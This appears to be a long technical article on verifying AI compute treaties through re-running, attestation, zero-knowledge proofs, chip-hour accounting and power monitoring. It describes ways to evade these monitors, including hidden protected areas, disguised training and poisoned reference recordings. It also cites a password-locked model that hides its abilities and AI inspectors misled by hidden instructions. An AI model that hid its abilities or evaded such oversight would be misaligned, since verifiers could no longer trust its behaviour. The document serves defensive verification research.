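All these checks happen after the computation has run. By the time a re-run exposes a forbidden model, someone may have copied its weights. However, the verifier can re-check old records with better software, so a cheating prover has to evade tests that do not exist yet.

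### Building the neutral facility

The facility must compute correctly for the verifier and keep the prover's secrets. Shavit imagines a cluster with no outside connection or permanent storage, controlled by a third party or jointly by both sides. He suggests building one for each type of chip.

It may be impossible to build a single machine that both the prover and the verifier trust. According to the system overview, arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The overview's design therefore uses at least three small clusters from different suppliers. The prover trusts one, the verifier another, and a third party the third. All the clusters receive the same data and repeat the same work, and a result leaves the system only if their results match.

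Each side can also use fast commercial chips that it does not trust. A simple, trusted computer gives the chips the inputs but not the recorded answer, so they can match that answer only by doing the computation.

Some risk of leakage remains. If the verifier's cluster deliberately disagrees with the others, the absence of a result leaks one bit, so the parties have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate. The prover's weights and users' conversations pass through machines that its rival built, and even a few leaked bits could matter. Placing a facility in every data centre keeps the data on site but creates more places to guard. A few shared facilities would be easier to protect, but the prover would have to transport its secrets to them.

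No such facility exists for rival states. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) proposes re-running declared work for another purpose, to measure how much energy it should take, and notes that no verifier can do this today. The verifier's chips and cooling would also differ from the prover's, so the measurement would never be exact. The system overview sets a target of weeks or months for deployment, but it is a working draft that does not settle how to install the equipment securely or supply it with power.

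### Rules that re-running can serve

Re-running is well suited to enforcing a rule that only approved models may run, because it can expose a fine-tuned copy of an approved model. If the operator ran the copy but declared the original, an exact re-run of the original would produce different intermediate numbers, and usually different answers.

To check compliance with a ban on certain training data, the facility can search the opened parts of a transcript for forbidden material. This works if the material makes up a substantial share of the data, but the small additions that Choi and colleagues' method cannot detect may be enough to teach a model something dangerous. Their protection against false transcripts also does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates the data during training and the prover therefore cannot commit to it in advance.

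To check limits on use, the facility must read prompts and answers. Deciding whether a conversation breaks a limit often takes judgement, and no inspection team could read thousands of samples a day. The system overview suggests using AI models as inspectors that would report only a verdict. A user or operator could try to mislead these models with instructions hidden in the text, and nobody has shown that they can reliably resist this.

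The verifier may need to see less content to check a rule that permits inference but forbids large training runs. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, another 2026 proposal, argues that inference naturally divides into separate compartments and that frontier training cannot. A chatbot's answer depends on fixed weights and one conversation, whereas a trained model depends on everything in its training data. If the prover can show that every output came from a small, separate computation, the verifier can rule out frontier training without learning what the computations were about. But the practice attempts in reinforcement learning are also small, separate computations, so a site that only generates them would probably pass.

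## Proving facts about hidden content

Re-running needs a neutral facility, which rival states do not yet have, and it puts the prover's weights on machines a rival may have built. Two other methods avoid this by producing evidence at the prover's own site. In trusted execution, the chip that runs the computation signs a statement of what it ran. In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover shows mathematically that a result is correct while keeping the underlying data secret.

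### A chip that signs for its own work

A trusted execution environment is the protected area of a chip that makes confidential computing possible. Suppose the chatbot's operator wants to show a regulator that a server runs an approved model behind a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents. Based on the account by a fellow at MIRI, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. The chip sets aside a protected area and encrypts the data that leaves it for memory, using a key that no software can read.
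2. As the machine starts, the chip hashes each layer of software that loads and adds the hash to a running record called a measurement.
3. The regulator sends a random number. The chip puts the number and the measurement into a report, called an attestation, and signs it. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report.
4. The regulator checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the approved software.
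5. Once the report passes, the developer releases the key that decrypts the weights, and users can send prompts.

The regulator learns which software the chip loaded but sees neither the weights nor the prompts. The hash alone doesn't show what the software does, so someone has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the program with that hash. The method hides the data but usually exposes the procedure to inspection. The fellow at MIRI leaves open whether an auditor could judge the code properly if the developer kept its proprietary parts secret.

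Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use designs of this kind to assure customers that nobody at the company can read their prompts. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a developer could also use the method to show that it did not use a certain dataset or that it ran a certain safety evaluation. They list extending the method to training on many chips as an open question. Nvidia's H100 can encrypt its traffic with the host computer, but the researchers expect the direct links between chips to need encryption hardware too.

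### The chain of trust

An attestation is only as reliable as the key that signs it. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to certify the key that signs attestations. A certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the secret key belongs to a genuine chip, so the verifier has to trust a manufacturer such as Nvidia, Intel or AMD. Anyone who obtains a chip's key, or can issue certificates, could sign a valid report for software that never ran. To rely on attestations from American chips, China would have to believe that no American agency had ever obtained such keys from the manufacturer. The United States would have the same worry about Chinese chips.

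Inspecting the manufacturer would help, but Harack and colleagues note that leading chip companies are extremely protective of the secrets inspectors would see. The prover also keeps the chips in its own building. Confidential computing mainly protects against hostile software, such as a program installed by a rogue cloud administrator, and researchers have repeatedly broken even that protection. The Plundervolt attack, for example, changed a processor's voltage to cause errors that revealed its keys. A state could also tap the wires between the processor and its memory. Harack and colleagues advise assuming that a great power with unrestricted physical access can defeat any safeguard in the hardware. Their own scheme strictly needs confidential computing only in the neutral facility, where both sides can guard the machines.

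The measurement may also be incomplete, which the security company Trail of Bits stressed as a source of vulnerabilities in its audit of WhatsApp's system. For example, if the chatbot's filter can be turned off in a settings file that the chip does not hash, the measurement is the same whether the filter is on or off.

Finally, an attestation covers one job and not the whole chip. The operator could start a second protected area on the same machine and never mention it. The fellow at MIRI considers 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the operator hides 1 per cent of their capacity:

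10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ operations per second

That is enough to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 116 days. Attestation therefore has to be combined with a way to account for the rest of the chip's time.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof removes the chip manufacturer from the chain. The verifier has to trust only the mathematics and its own computer. To prove that an answer came from an approved model, the parties go through four steps:

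1. **Commit.** The prover publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. **Compute.** The prover runs the model and keeps the intermediate numbers.
3. **Prove.** The prover expresses the computation as a long list of equations, called constraints. It then produces a short proof that it knows hidden numbers that satisfy all of them and that the weights among those numbers match the commitment.
4. **Check.** The verifier tests the proof, which takes far less work than producing it.

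Checking can be cheap because a random test can expose an error without repeating the work. Suppose the prover claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives *C*, and each table has 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the calculation takes about 69 billion multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random column of numbers, *r*, and check that:

A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes about 50 million multiplications, and if even one entry in *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. The test alone doesn't hide any of the numbers. Proof systems apply similar random tests to committed numbers and add more randomness to hide them.

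The test requires exact arithmetic, but AI chips round their results, so the two sides could differ slightly even when the prover is honest. Most proof systems therefore convert the model to whole-number arithmetic and prove the converted model's computation instead. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this acceptable for inference but not for training, where the verifier wants to know what the chips actually did.

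### Hidden weights and a visible architecture

Even a zero-knowledge proof reveals something about a model's architecture, because the verifier has to know which equations the hidden numbers satisfy, and those equations follow from the architecture.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, demonstrate this with a system called ezkl. It turns a model into a set of equations and generates two keys, one for making proofs and one for checking them. The developer can then prove the model's score on a public test without revealing its weights. They acknowledge that the proof system still reveals the general architecture, such as whether the model is a transformer, the type behind most chatbots. They think future work could hide some details, such as the number of layers, but the proofs would be larger.

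*NanoZK* (2026) describes a system that proves each layer separately so that many machines can share the work. The prover publishes a hash of every layer's output, so the verifier can count the hashes to find the number of layers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also assumes that the prover and the verifier both know the architecture.

These proofs are content checks because they take weights and data as input, but they keep that content secret and disclose only its form, such as the model's architecture. A spy needs a probe and considerable skill to learn the architecture from a power signal, whereas here the prover supplies it with the proof. This reveals nothing new if the developer's design is already public, but a developer with a secret design might give away less by accepting a power meter on its building's supply line.

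To avoid this leak, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a public checking program that takes the architecture as one of its hidden inputs, so the same program works for any model. The auditor could still infer the number of layers and the model's approximate scale.

### What the proofs cost in 2026

All the systems in the table have produced proofs except the last, which is a proposal.

| System | What the proof establishes | Largest model | Proving time |
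|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl (South and colleagues) | The model produced one token | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes |
| zkLLM (2024) | The model processed one text correctly | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes |
| *Sable* (2026), without secrecy so far | The same, with every rounding step exact | 32 billion | About 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | One step of light fine-tuning was correct | 13 billion | About 250 seconds |
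| *zkLLMPoT* (2026) | The model's score on 512 tokens that an auditor chose | 13 billion | 131 seconds, plus about half an hour to commit to the weights |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | A whole pre-training run followed its declared procedure | 100 billion to 1 trillion (target) | Not built |

Proofs of inference have become much faster. zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token, according to *Sable*, which reports 0.48 to 0.75 for its own proofs of a 32-billion-parameter model. Part of the gain comes from a faster chip, and Sable does not yet hide the weights. FlashProve, another 2026 system, hides them and takes 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter and token for a much larger mixture-of-experts model, running on an H100 with 24 processor cores.

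Ordinary inference takes two operations per parameter per token, which an H100 working at 20 per cent of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second completes in about 0.01 picoseconds. A FlashProve proof therefore takes roughly 56 times as long as generating the answer. The chatbot's operator would need about 224,000 extra chips to prove everything its 4,000 chips produce, but only about 224 to prove one answer in a thousand. Long conversations would require more chips, because FlashProve's figure is for texts of 1,024 tokens.

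Proving a sample is practical because the proof can come later. In what South and colleagues call "predict, then prove", the operator answers at once, saves what the proof will need and produces a proof only if someone challenges the answer. The guarantee is slightly weaker because a later proof shows only that the committed model can produce the answer, not that this model answered the user.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a faster but less private method. The prover commits to all the intermediate numbers, and the verifier checks a few random paths from the output back to the input. Proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but the prover has to reveal the numbers along each checked path, and the test can only rule out a substantially different model.

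#### Proofs about training

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is harder to prove than inference because it takes a long time, it often involves randomness, and each step depends on the one before. VeriLoRA covers only a method of fine-tuning that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the rest of the model fixed. At 250 seconds a step, proving 1,000 steps would take nearly three days. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that existing methods would multiply the cost of training a large model by about 500,000.

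*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that every training update was correct from proofs of some property of the training or its result. *zkLLMPoT* is the second kind. It proves how well the finished weights perform on text the auditor picks, and the computation this takes does not depend on the length of the training run. Such a proof could show that the developer has a model of a certain quality, but not which data the developer used or whether the training stayed under a compute cap.

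*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a design better suited to rules about data. The developer proves that each update used only permitted examples, in the declared order and within agreed quotas. The verifier receives hashes, totals and confirmation that the run followed the policy, but none of the examples.

### A proposal for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs could cover the pre-training of the largest models if the proof system checked samples of the work instead of repeating all of it. Before training, the developer commits to its dataset, starting weights and a precise description of the procedure. During training, the developer's chips hash six sets of intermediate numbers in every layer at every step, and network taps hash the traffic between machines.

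An auditor can then challenge any step. The developer reruns it on its own chips from stored weights and passes the requested numbers to the proof system. The proof shows that these numbers match the earlier hashes and that the sampled results are correct, including the chip's actual rounding. With 4,605 samples, the chance of missing an error is about 10⁻²⁰ if it affects 1 per cent of the entries, but about 63 per cent if it affects 0.01 per cent.

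The proofs can also carry a running total of operations, calculated from the hidden description of each step. If the developer committed to a cap at the start, it could not produce a valid proof for a step that pushed the total over the cap. The total would not include operations on chips outside the declared run.

The target is an overhead in single-digit percentages. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with a training budget of $100 million, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate:

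- 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for making the chips' results exactly repeatable
- 0.5 to 1.5 per cent for the hashing
- less than 0.1 per cent for storing recent weights

The total is about 2 to 10 per cent, or $2 million to $10 million. It excludes the proofs themselves, which they expect to cost a fraction of a per cent of the budget.

These figures do not come from a working system. The range for repeatability is for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, and the range for hashing assumes better software than the version that adds 1.6 to 3.3 per cent. Many large runs also split individual layers between the chips in a server. Making that repeatable with current software reduces the bandwidth between those chips by 64 to 89 per cent, which the estimate does not include.

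The proposal lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is the backward pass, because nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips actually use. The first goal is to prove it for a model with just a million parameters, and failure there could force a redesign. Hardware faults are another problem, because a run of this size might have 100 to 1,000 silent errors, and a developer could try to pass off deliberate changes as faults. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, runs across several data centres or reinforcement learning.

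If work on all these problems goes well, the 36-month estimate would put a proof of concept in mid-2029. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare this with six to ten years for new chips designed for verification. The overhead of inference proofs has fallen fast enough to make their optimism about cryptography reasonable, but those gains do not show that proofs of the backward pass will work.

### Choosing the test

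ZkAudit, a system described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, lets a developer prove that its committed weights came from its committed data. Auditors can later request the result of any function of the two. Even if the cryptography works perfectly, the proof guarantees only that the result is correct, and someone still has to choose which function to compute. South and colleagues warn that a developer could train a model to do well on a known test and then faithfully serve that same model, in which case every proof would pass even if the model were bad.

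Harack and colleagues examine this problem for training algorithms, which may be the most sensitive part of a declaration. They imagine a developer that has a secret method for training stronger models and uses it to build one that hides most of its abilities unless the prompt contains a password. The model looks compliant in every test, and the only signs of the deception may be in the training code or data.

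The verifier could ask a sealed facility whether the code uses a certain technique and receive only "yes" or "no". But each answer gives a rival some information about the developer's methods, and a series of answers could reveal a good deal about the code. Harack and colleagues would therefore let the prover read each test and refuse it. A prover that has read the test, however, can write code that passes it without meeting its purpose. Harack and colleagues expect the two sides to keep proposing alternatives to each other, and say it is unclear where this would end.

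Secret tests of a finished model can also serve as espionage. In another example from Harack and colleagues, a verifier tests whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The result shows the verifier how to hide from the prover's weapons. The prover will therefore want to check the tests, and the verifier may then have to check the prover's work.

Zero-knowledge proofs don't work well for secret tests because the prover runs the model and makes the proof, so it has to see the questions. If it has already committed to the weights, it cannot change that model, but it can prepare its next model for those questions. Trusted execution can hide the model from the verifier and the questions from the prover, as long as both sides trust the chip.

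#### Proposed remedies

Publishing the training code would remove the need for secrecy, but few leading developers would agree to it. Harack and colleagues suggest an escrow as a compromise, in which the developer commits to its code and publishes it a few years later, or sooner if it wants to train a very large model. Meanwhile, a domestic regulator could read the code in full and record its verdict in a public registry. A false verdict would damage the regulator's credibility, although a rival state may already distrust the regulator.

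A facility could also study what the code does without disclosing it. It would use the hidden code to train small models on known data and measure how quickly they improve with size. If the developer's large model performed far below that trend, it might have hidden abilities. A more open version would give the public access to a small model made with the same algorithm and similar data. Harack and colleagues think this might not work for military models, because even a small one could reveal what the large one is for.

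Other researchers could improve open methods until these nearly match the secret ones, which would leave less room for a hidden advantage. But this would also help more people build powerful models.

The verifier could commit to its test before seeing how the prover will check it for spying. A verifier that meant to spy would then risk being caught, or embarrassing itself by refusing a plainly harmless check. Each check works only once, since the verifier can prepare for it the next time. The parties could also agree that any code or test will be subject to checks that nobody has written yet. Harack and colleagues expect this to discourage anyone who plans to submit code or a test that differs from what they declared.

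When automated tests cannot settle a question, a human assessor could examine the material inside the facility and send out one bit per judgement. An assessor can use common sense, but nobody can erase what the assessor remembers. Harack and colleagues mention restrictions on assessors that range from a ban on working for governments or AI companies to years of living at an isolated site. They consider the harshest restrictions unworkable in most cases, but possibly worth keeping for a dispute that could otherwise end the agreement.

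Even skilled assessors with full access might not find a password-locked ability. For that case, Harack and colleagues suggest limiting models to just below the smallest size that experts believe could pose a serious threat. This limit does not depend on assessors finding the right question, but it also forbids harmless models above that size. Like a compute cap, it would have to be lowered as training methods improved.

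## Combining the two and acting on an alarm

Re-runs, attestations and proofs can show what a declared computation did, but they miss any work the operator never declared. Chip counts and power meters cover every chip in the building but cannot identify what the chips compute. A verifier can therefore run structural checks on all the chips continuously, and run content checks only on random samples and on whatever sets off an alarm. Harack and colleagues judge that rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort. In one scheme they describe, simple monitoring devices sit in the prover's data centres, and private tests run in a separate data centre that both sides verify.

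Suppose two rival states ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. One declares a site with 10,000 H100s, in 78 groups of 128 plus 16 spares, all serving the 70-billion-parameter model from earlier examples. In the framework of Baker and colleagues, the other state must establish four things.

| What the verifier must establish | Structural evidence | Content evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work really ran | Signals that match the declaration | Re-runs of random samples |
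| The declared work obeys the rule | Size and rhythm of the work | Tests of the code, weights and data |
| The 10,000 chips did nothing else large | Chip-hours, power and wiring | Records from the time of an alarm |
| No other large cluster exists | Tracking of chips from factory to scrapyard | None |

Measurements at the declared site cannot resolve the case in the last row. Cankaya's essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* leaves hidden data centres out of its technical design, although he considers them a very important problem and expects the solutions to be mostly political.

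### Compute accounting

To check the third row, the verifier can add up the chip-hours at the site, subtract those it has verified, and assess whether the rest could have been used for a violation. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours.

| Entry for the month | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| All declared chips | 7,200,000 |
| Idle time, confirmed by low power draw | −1,000,000 |
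| Serving, confirmed from records and re-runs | −6,000,000 |
| Unexplained | 200,000 |

Baker and colleagues note that training commonly reaches about 50 per cent of a chip's peak rate. For an H100, this comes to about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour, so the unexplained time could hold:

200,000 × 1.8 × 10¹⁸ = 3.6 × 10²³ operations

That is about a third of the limit, so this month's remainder is too small to hold a forbidden run. The combined remainder from three such months, or from three such sites in one month, could hold one, so the verifier has to add up remainders across both months and sites. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin, for example by setting the threshold for each part of the check at half the overall limit.

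The largest entry is also the hardest to verify. Suppose the month's records contain 30.9 trillion tokens, which take 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations at two per parameter for each token. If the chips ran at 20 per cent of their peak, this work would take 6 million chip-hours. A verifier that assumed 25 per cent would count only 4.8 million. The unexplained time would then rise to 1.4 million chip-hours, enough for two and a half times the limit, and an honest operator would fail the check because its software was slower than the verifier expected.

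Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work and how well engineers have tuned it. They suggest estimating the utilisation achievable in practice for each kind of work and helping operators reach it, possibly with compensation. The verifier could also count the hours in which a chip's signal matched its declared work. That count does not depend on utilisation, but an operator might fit the declared work into fewer hours while keeping the signal the same.

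An operator can also inflate its declaration by claiming to have run the same job twice, or by submitting code full of useless steps that it never ran. Baker and colleagues propose searching for duplicate records and analysing the code for unused calculations, and they consider the second problem harder.

### What an energy total can rule out

Another way to check that all the work is accounted for is to estimate the total from the energy the chips used. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham) calculates how much work an operator could hide without using more energy than an honest operator might have used.

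The amount of hidden work an energy check can miss depends on how much the energy per operation can vary. On an A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. Multiplying zeros, for example, takes less energy. The verifier cannot see the numbers, so it has to accept any total up to the higher figure. A cheating operator can run the declared work at the lower figure and use the remaining energy for hidden work, which takes as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation in an 8-bit format.

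Let *h* be the share of the chip's 16-bit capacity that the declared work takes up. In the same units, the hidden work cannot exceed the smaller of two limits:

energy limit = 2.14 × h + 0.26

time limit = 2 × (1 − h)

The 2.14 is the difference between the two energy figures divided by 0.51, and the 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The time limit is twice the time the declared work leaves free, because an A100's peak rate is twice as high with 8-bit numbers. Both limits equal 1.16 at *h* = 0.42, so at worst the energy total cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's 16-bit capacity.

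Each row of the following table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work that energy cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| Energy used and the format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs as much energy as the language-model calculations they measured | 0.071 |
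| The chip was already warmed up and loaded | 0.059 |

The first figure is deliberately pessimistic, because it is calculated with every uncertain quantity set in the cheat's favour. In a direct test, the researchers matched the energy of honest runs while hiding work equal to as much as 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true worst case therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

Re-running the declared work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed, because chips change their voltage along with their clock, and voltage affects how much energy every operation uses. No method of checking the clock is ready for use, and without one the bound stays at about 1. The 0.34 figure also assumes that the verifier's chips use almost the same energy per operation as the prover's. If they differ by 0.2 picojoules per operation, it rises to about 0.54.

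Kimpson, Baker and Graham doubt that anyone could pre-train a frontier model with 8-bit integers. If the hidden work has to use a 16-bit format, the bound is 0.66 without re-running and 0.23 with it. At the 10,000-chip site, with a combined peak of 10¹⁹ operations per second, hidden work at those rates would reach the 10²⁴ limit in about 42 hours and 5 days, respectively. Even at 0.059, it would take about 20 days. These times are illustrative, because the measurements come from A100s, the energy readings come from the chips' own counters, and the researchers do not settle the bound for a whole facility.

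Total energy is therefore weak evidence for this ban, but the bound doesn't reflect how the power draw varies over time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* simulated eight disguises, and only one defeated the site detector, by varying the amount of work in each iteration to an extreme degree. In small-scale training, this disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same quality. If that held at scale, matching a 10²⁴-operation run would take between 1.1 and 2 million chip-hours instead of about 560,000, so the disguise would leave more chip-hours unaccounted for.

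### The alarm load

Kimpson's signature check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. If that rate carried over unchanged to every chip at the site, the verifier would face:

10,000 × 24 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 27,000 alarms a day

This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the only alarm came while the chip was idle and a single event gives a very imprecise estimate of the rate. The 95 per cent range runs from about 700 to 150,000 a day.

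No inspection team could investigate 27,000 alarms a day, so the verifier can wait to open a case until alarms repeat or coincide. This works because a large training run should disturb many chips for a long time, whereas random errors are scattered. The next table assumes that false alarms are independent.

| When the verifier opens a case | False cases per day |
|---|---|
| After any alarm | 27,000 |
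| After three alarms on one chip within an hour | 54 |
| After five alarms in one group of 128 within a minute | 0.6 |

The second rule needs an addition, because uninterrupted training would cause one long alarm instead of several short ones. Even 54 cases a day may be too many. If inspectors could examine only ten, a real violation among the 54 would have about an 18 per cent chance of being examined.

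The third rule best fits a ban on large runs, but it can miss training on a few chips in each group. Four chips in each of the 78 groups provide about 225,000 chip-hours a month, so a run that used them fully would take two and a half months to reach the limit. The accounts should show the missing time before then, and a bandwidth limit between groups would slow the run much more.

False alarms are unlikely to be fully independent. A software update could change every chip's signal at once, and thousands of chips may go idle together at night. Coincident alarms would then be far more common than in the table. They would also be easier to explain, since one update can cause thousands of them.

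Adding up evidence over a whole day helps as well, as it did for the site detector.

### From an alarm to an answer

One night, 120 of the 128 chips in a group go into alarm for six hours. Before contacting anyone, the verifier can work out how much computation the group could have done. It had 768 chip-hours, enough for about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.14 per cent of the limit. At that rate, the group would need about two years of such nights to complete a forbidden run, so the verifier has time to ask questions. If 5,000 chips had gone into alarm, they could reach the limit in less than five days, and the verifier might want them switched off before asking questions.

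Baker and colleagues recommend starting with a request for clarification, citing the standing consultative commissions that have handled such questions in arms control. Here the operator replies that it moved a new service to the group that evening. The service reads long documents and returns one-line answers, so nearly all its work is prefill. The operator had declared only ordinary chat, and the reference recordings included no chips doing only prefill. In Kimpson's tests, leaving prefill out of the reference had the same effect.

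**Inspect.** Inspectors confirm that the group still has the same chips and cables and that its bandwidth limiter works. They could also test its memory with a method Cankaya describes, in which the verifier fills the memory with random data and then asks for random pieces of it back. If the answers arrive too quickly to have come from elsewhere, the memory has no room left for a half-trained model. He estimates that this would take tens of minutes for a group's working memory and hours for its disks, and the group could not serve users during that time.

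The neutral facility re-runs 300 randomly chosen records of the night's traffic, and all of them match, so it is unlikely that more than 1 per cent of the night's records are false. The verifier then checks how much of the chips' time the records account for. At 40 per cent utilisation, a reasonable figure for prefill, processing the 7.5 billion tokens in the records would take about 729 of the 768 chip-hours. In the other 39 chip-hours, the chips could perform only 7 × 10¹⁹ operations.

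The inspectors record an incomplete declaration rather than a forbidden training run, and the operator corrects it. The inspectors still have to add recordings of the new service to the reference, and an operator could trigger an alarm on purpose to get new recordings added. Kimpson found that mixing 18 five-second windows of training into the 340 windows used to set his threshold was enough to hide one kind of disguised training completely. The new recordings therefore need the same witnesses and test runs as the original ones.

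**Escalate.** If the records had not matched, the verifier could have sampled far more of them from that group. Baker and colleagues list further steps, each more costly than the last:

- letting the sealed tests release more than a yes or no
- letting people read the declarations, starting with the operator's own staff and ending with the verifier's inspectors
- switching off some or all of the clusters during the investigation
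- imposing part of a penalty, so that a state gains nothing by committing many ambiguous violations

Cankaya stresses that the procedure has to end in a finding of either technical error or bad faith. The system will deter less if a state can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, and the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating. He cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons to show the danger of acting on ambiguous signs. He wants thorough testing before deployment to identify common false alarms and their causes.

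### The dispute over coarse checks

In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, Cankaya argues that coarse totals will not be enough to stop covert development. He wants evidence that identifies each workload, normally its input and output tokens, so that a facility can test the workload against whatever rules the parties adopt. These include rules on what a model may be used for and what data it may learn from.

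His adversary is a state with some of the world's best hackers, but one that wants to cheat without anyone noticing. Such a state has a reason to hold back when:

chance of detection × cost of exposure > expected gain

With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the loss from exposure would have to be more than five times the expected gain to deter a violation. Randomly sampling identifiable evidence can raise that chance with little effort, because the verifier needs to catch the state in only one of the samples.

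Critics reply that an early agreement needs only a good chance of noticing large violations. They argue that a coarse detector can label a cluster's work "possibly training" from measurements that cloud companies already collect, and inspectors can then investigate. This position assumes that the agreement's rule is about scale and that an adversary would have to cheat on a large scale to benefit.

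The critics also object that exact re-running burdens all lawful work, because every library, custom program and software update has to give repeatable results, and that operators might move important work to chips outside the agreement to avoid this. The objection is weaker for inference than for training, because ordinary software can already give repeatable results for inference.

False alarms are a problem for both approaches. A state could keep its cheating within the normal range of errors until inspectors learn to ignore the alarms. Cankaya's design would have the same problem if it relied on AI inspectors to judge a conversation's purpose, since they would make mistakes.

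For the ban on large runs, the critics have the better case. Baker and colleagues agree that the verifier need not check every detail of how models are used if it can establish how much computing went into training. The United Nations brief says a verifier could check the split between training and inference now or soon. But Baker and colleagues also consider high-level classification too coarse to verify compliance on its own. The example site illustrates the problem, because its accounts depend mostly on 6 million chip-hours of serving that the verifier could confirm only by re-running samples.

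Cankaya is right about rules on approved models, training data or topics of use, which fail the same-form test. His case also gets stronger over time, because better training methods make the same number of unexplained chip-hours more dangerous. Baker and colleagues therefore expect external sensors to work best in the early years of an agreement, when a fairly large margin of error may still be tolerable.

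### Independent layers

A verifier can compensate for imperfect checks by using several that fail for different reasons. Baker and colleagues propose six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They describe the layers as largely independent, and each could in principle cover all four rows of the first table. The layers that rely on people need the least preparation. It will probably be possible to circumvent the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

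Suppose, for illustration, that one layer misses a certain violation 20 per cent of the time and another misses it 5 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that both miss it is:

0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01

Two mediocre checks would then catch 99 per cent of such violations. But suppose that in 4 per cent of cases the operator has found a trick that defeats both, and that the layers' separate miss rates stay at 20 and 5 per cent. The chance that both miss rises to about 4.2 per cent, about four times the 1 per cent given by the product rule, and almost all of it comes from the shared weakness.

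Such weaknesses are easy to build in by accident. At the example site, the chip-hour accounts and the signature check both start from the same list of 10,000 chips, so both would miss chips in a hidden room. Batteries that smooth the power supply could blur the readings of more than one sensor. Cankaya warns that when computers in the neutral facility check each other, they need parts from separate suppliers and should share as little code as possible.

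Evidence from people and evidence from sensors fail in different ways. Tampering with thousands of probes would require technicians, any of whom might report it, so a whistleblower programme also makes the probes harder to defeat. Developing a model can also involve many potential whistleblowers. Meta's paper on Llama 3, for example, named 529 contributors. Baker and colleagues caution that a state could involve only a small, loyal group in a violation, and that automation may reduce the number of people who know what a cluster is doing.

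The product rule applies only to checks that the same violation must get past. If the checks at declared sites catch 99 per cent of violations but the search for hidden sites catches 30 per cent, a cheating state will build a hidden site, and its chance of getting caught will be close to 30 per cent. Baker and colleagues call the least reliable part of a system its weak link. Here, another sensor on the 10,000 declared chips would add almost nothing to the chance of detection, but better tracking of chips as they leave the factory could raise it a great deal.
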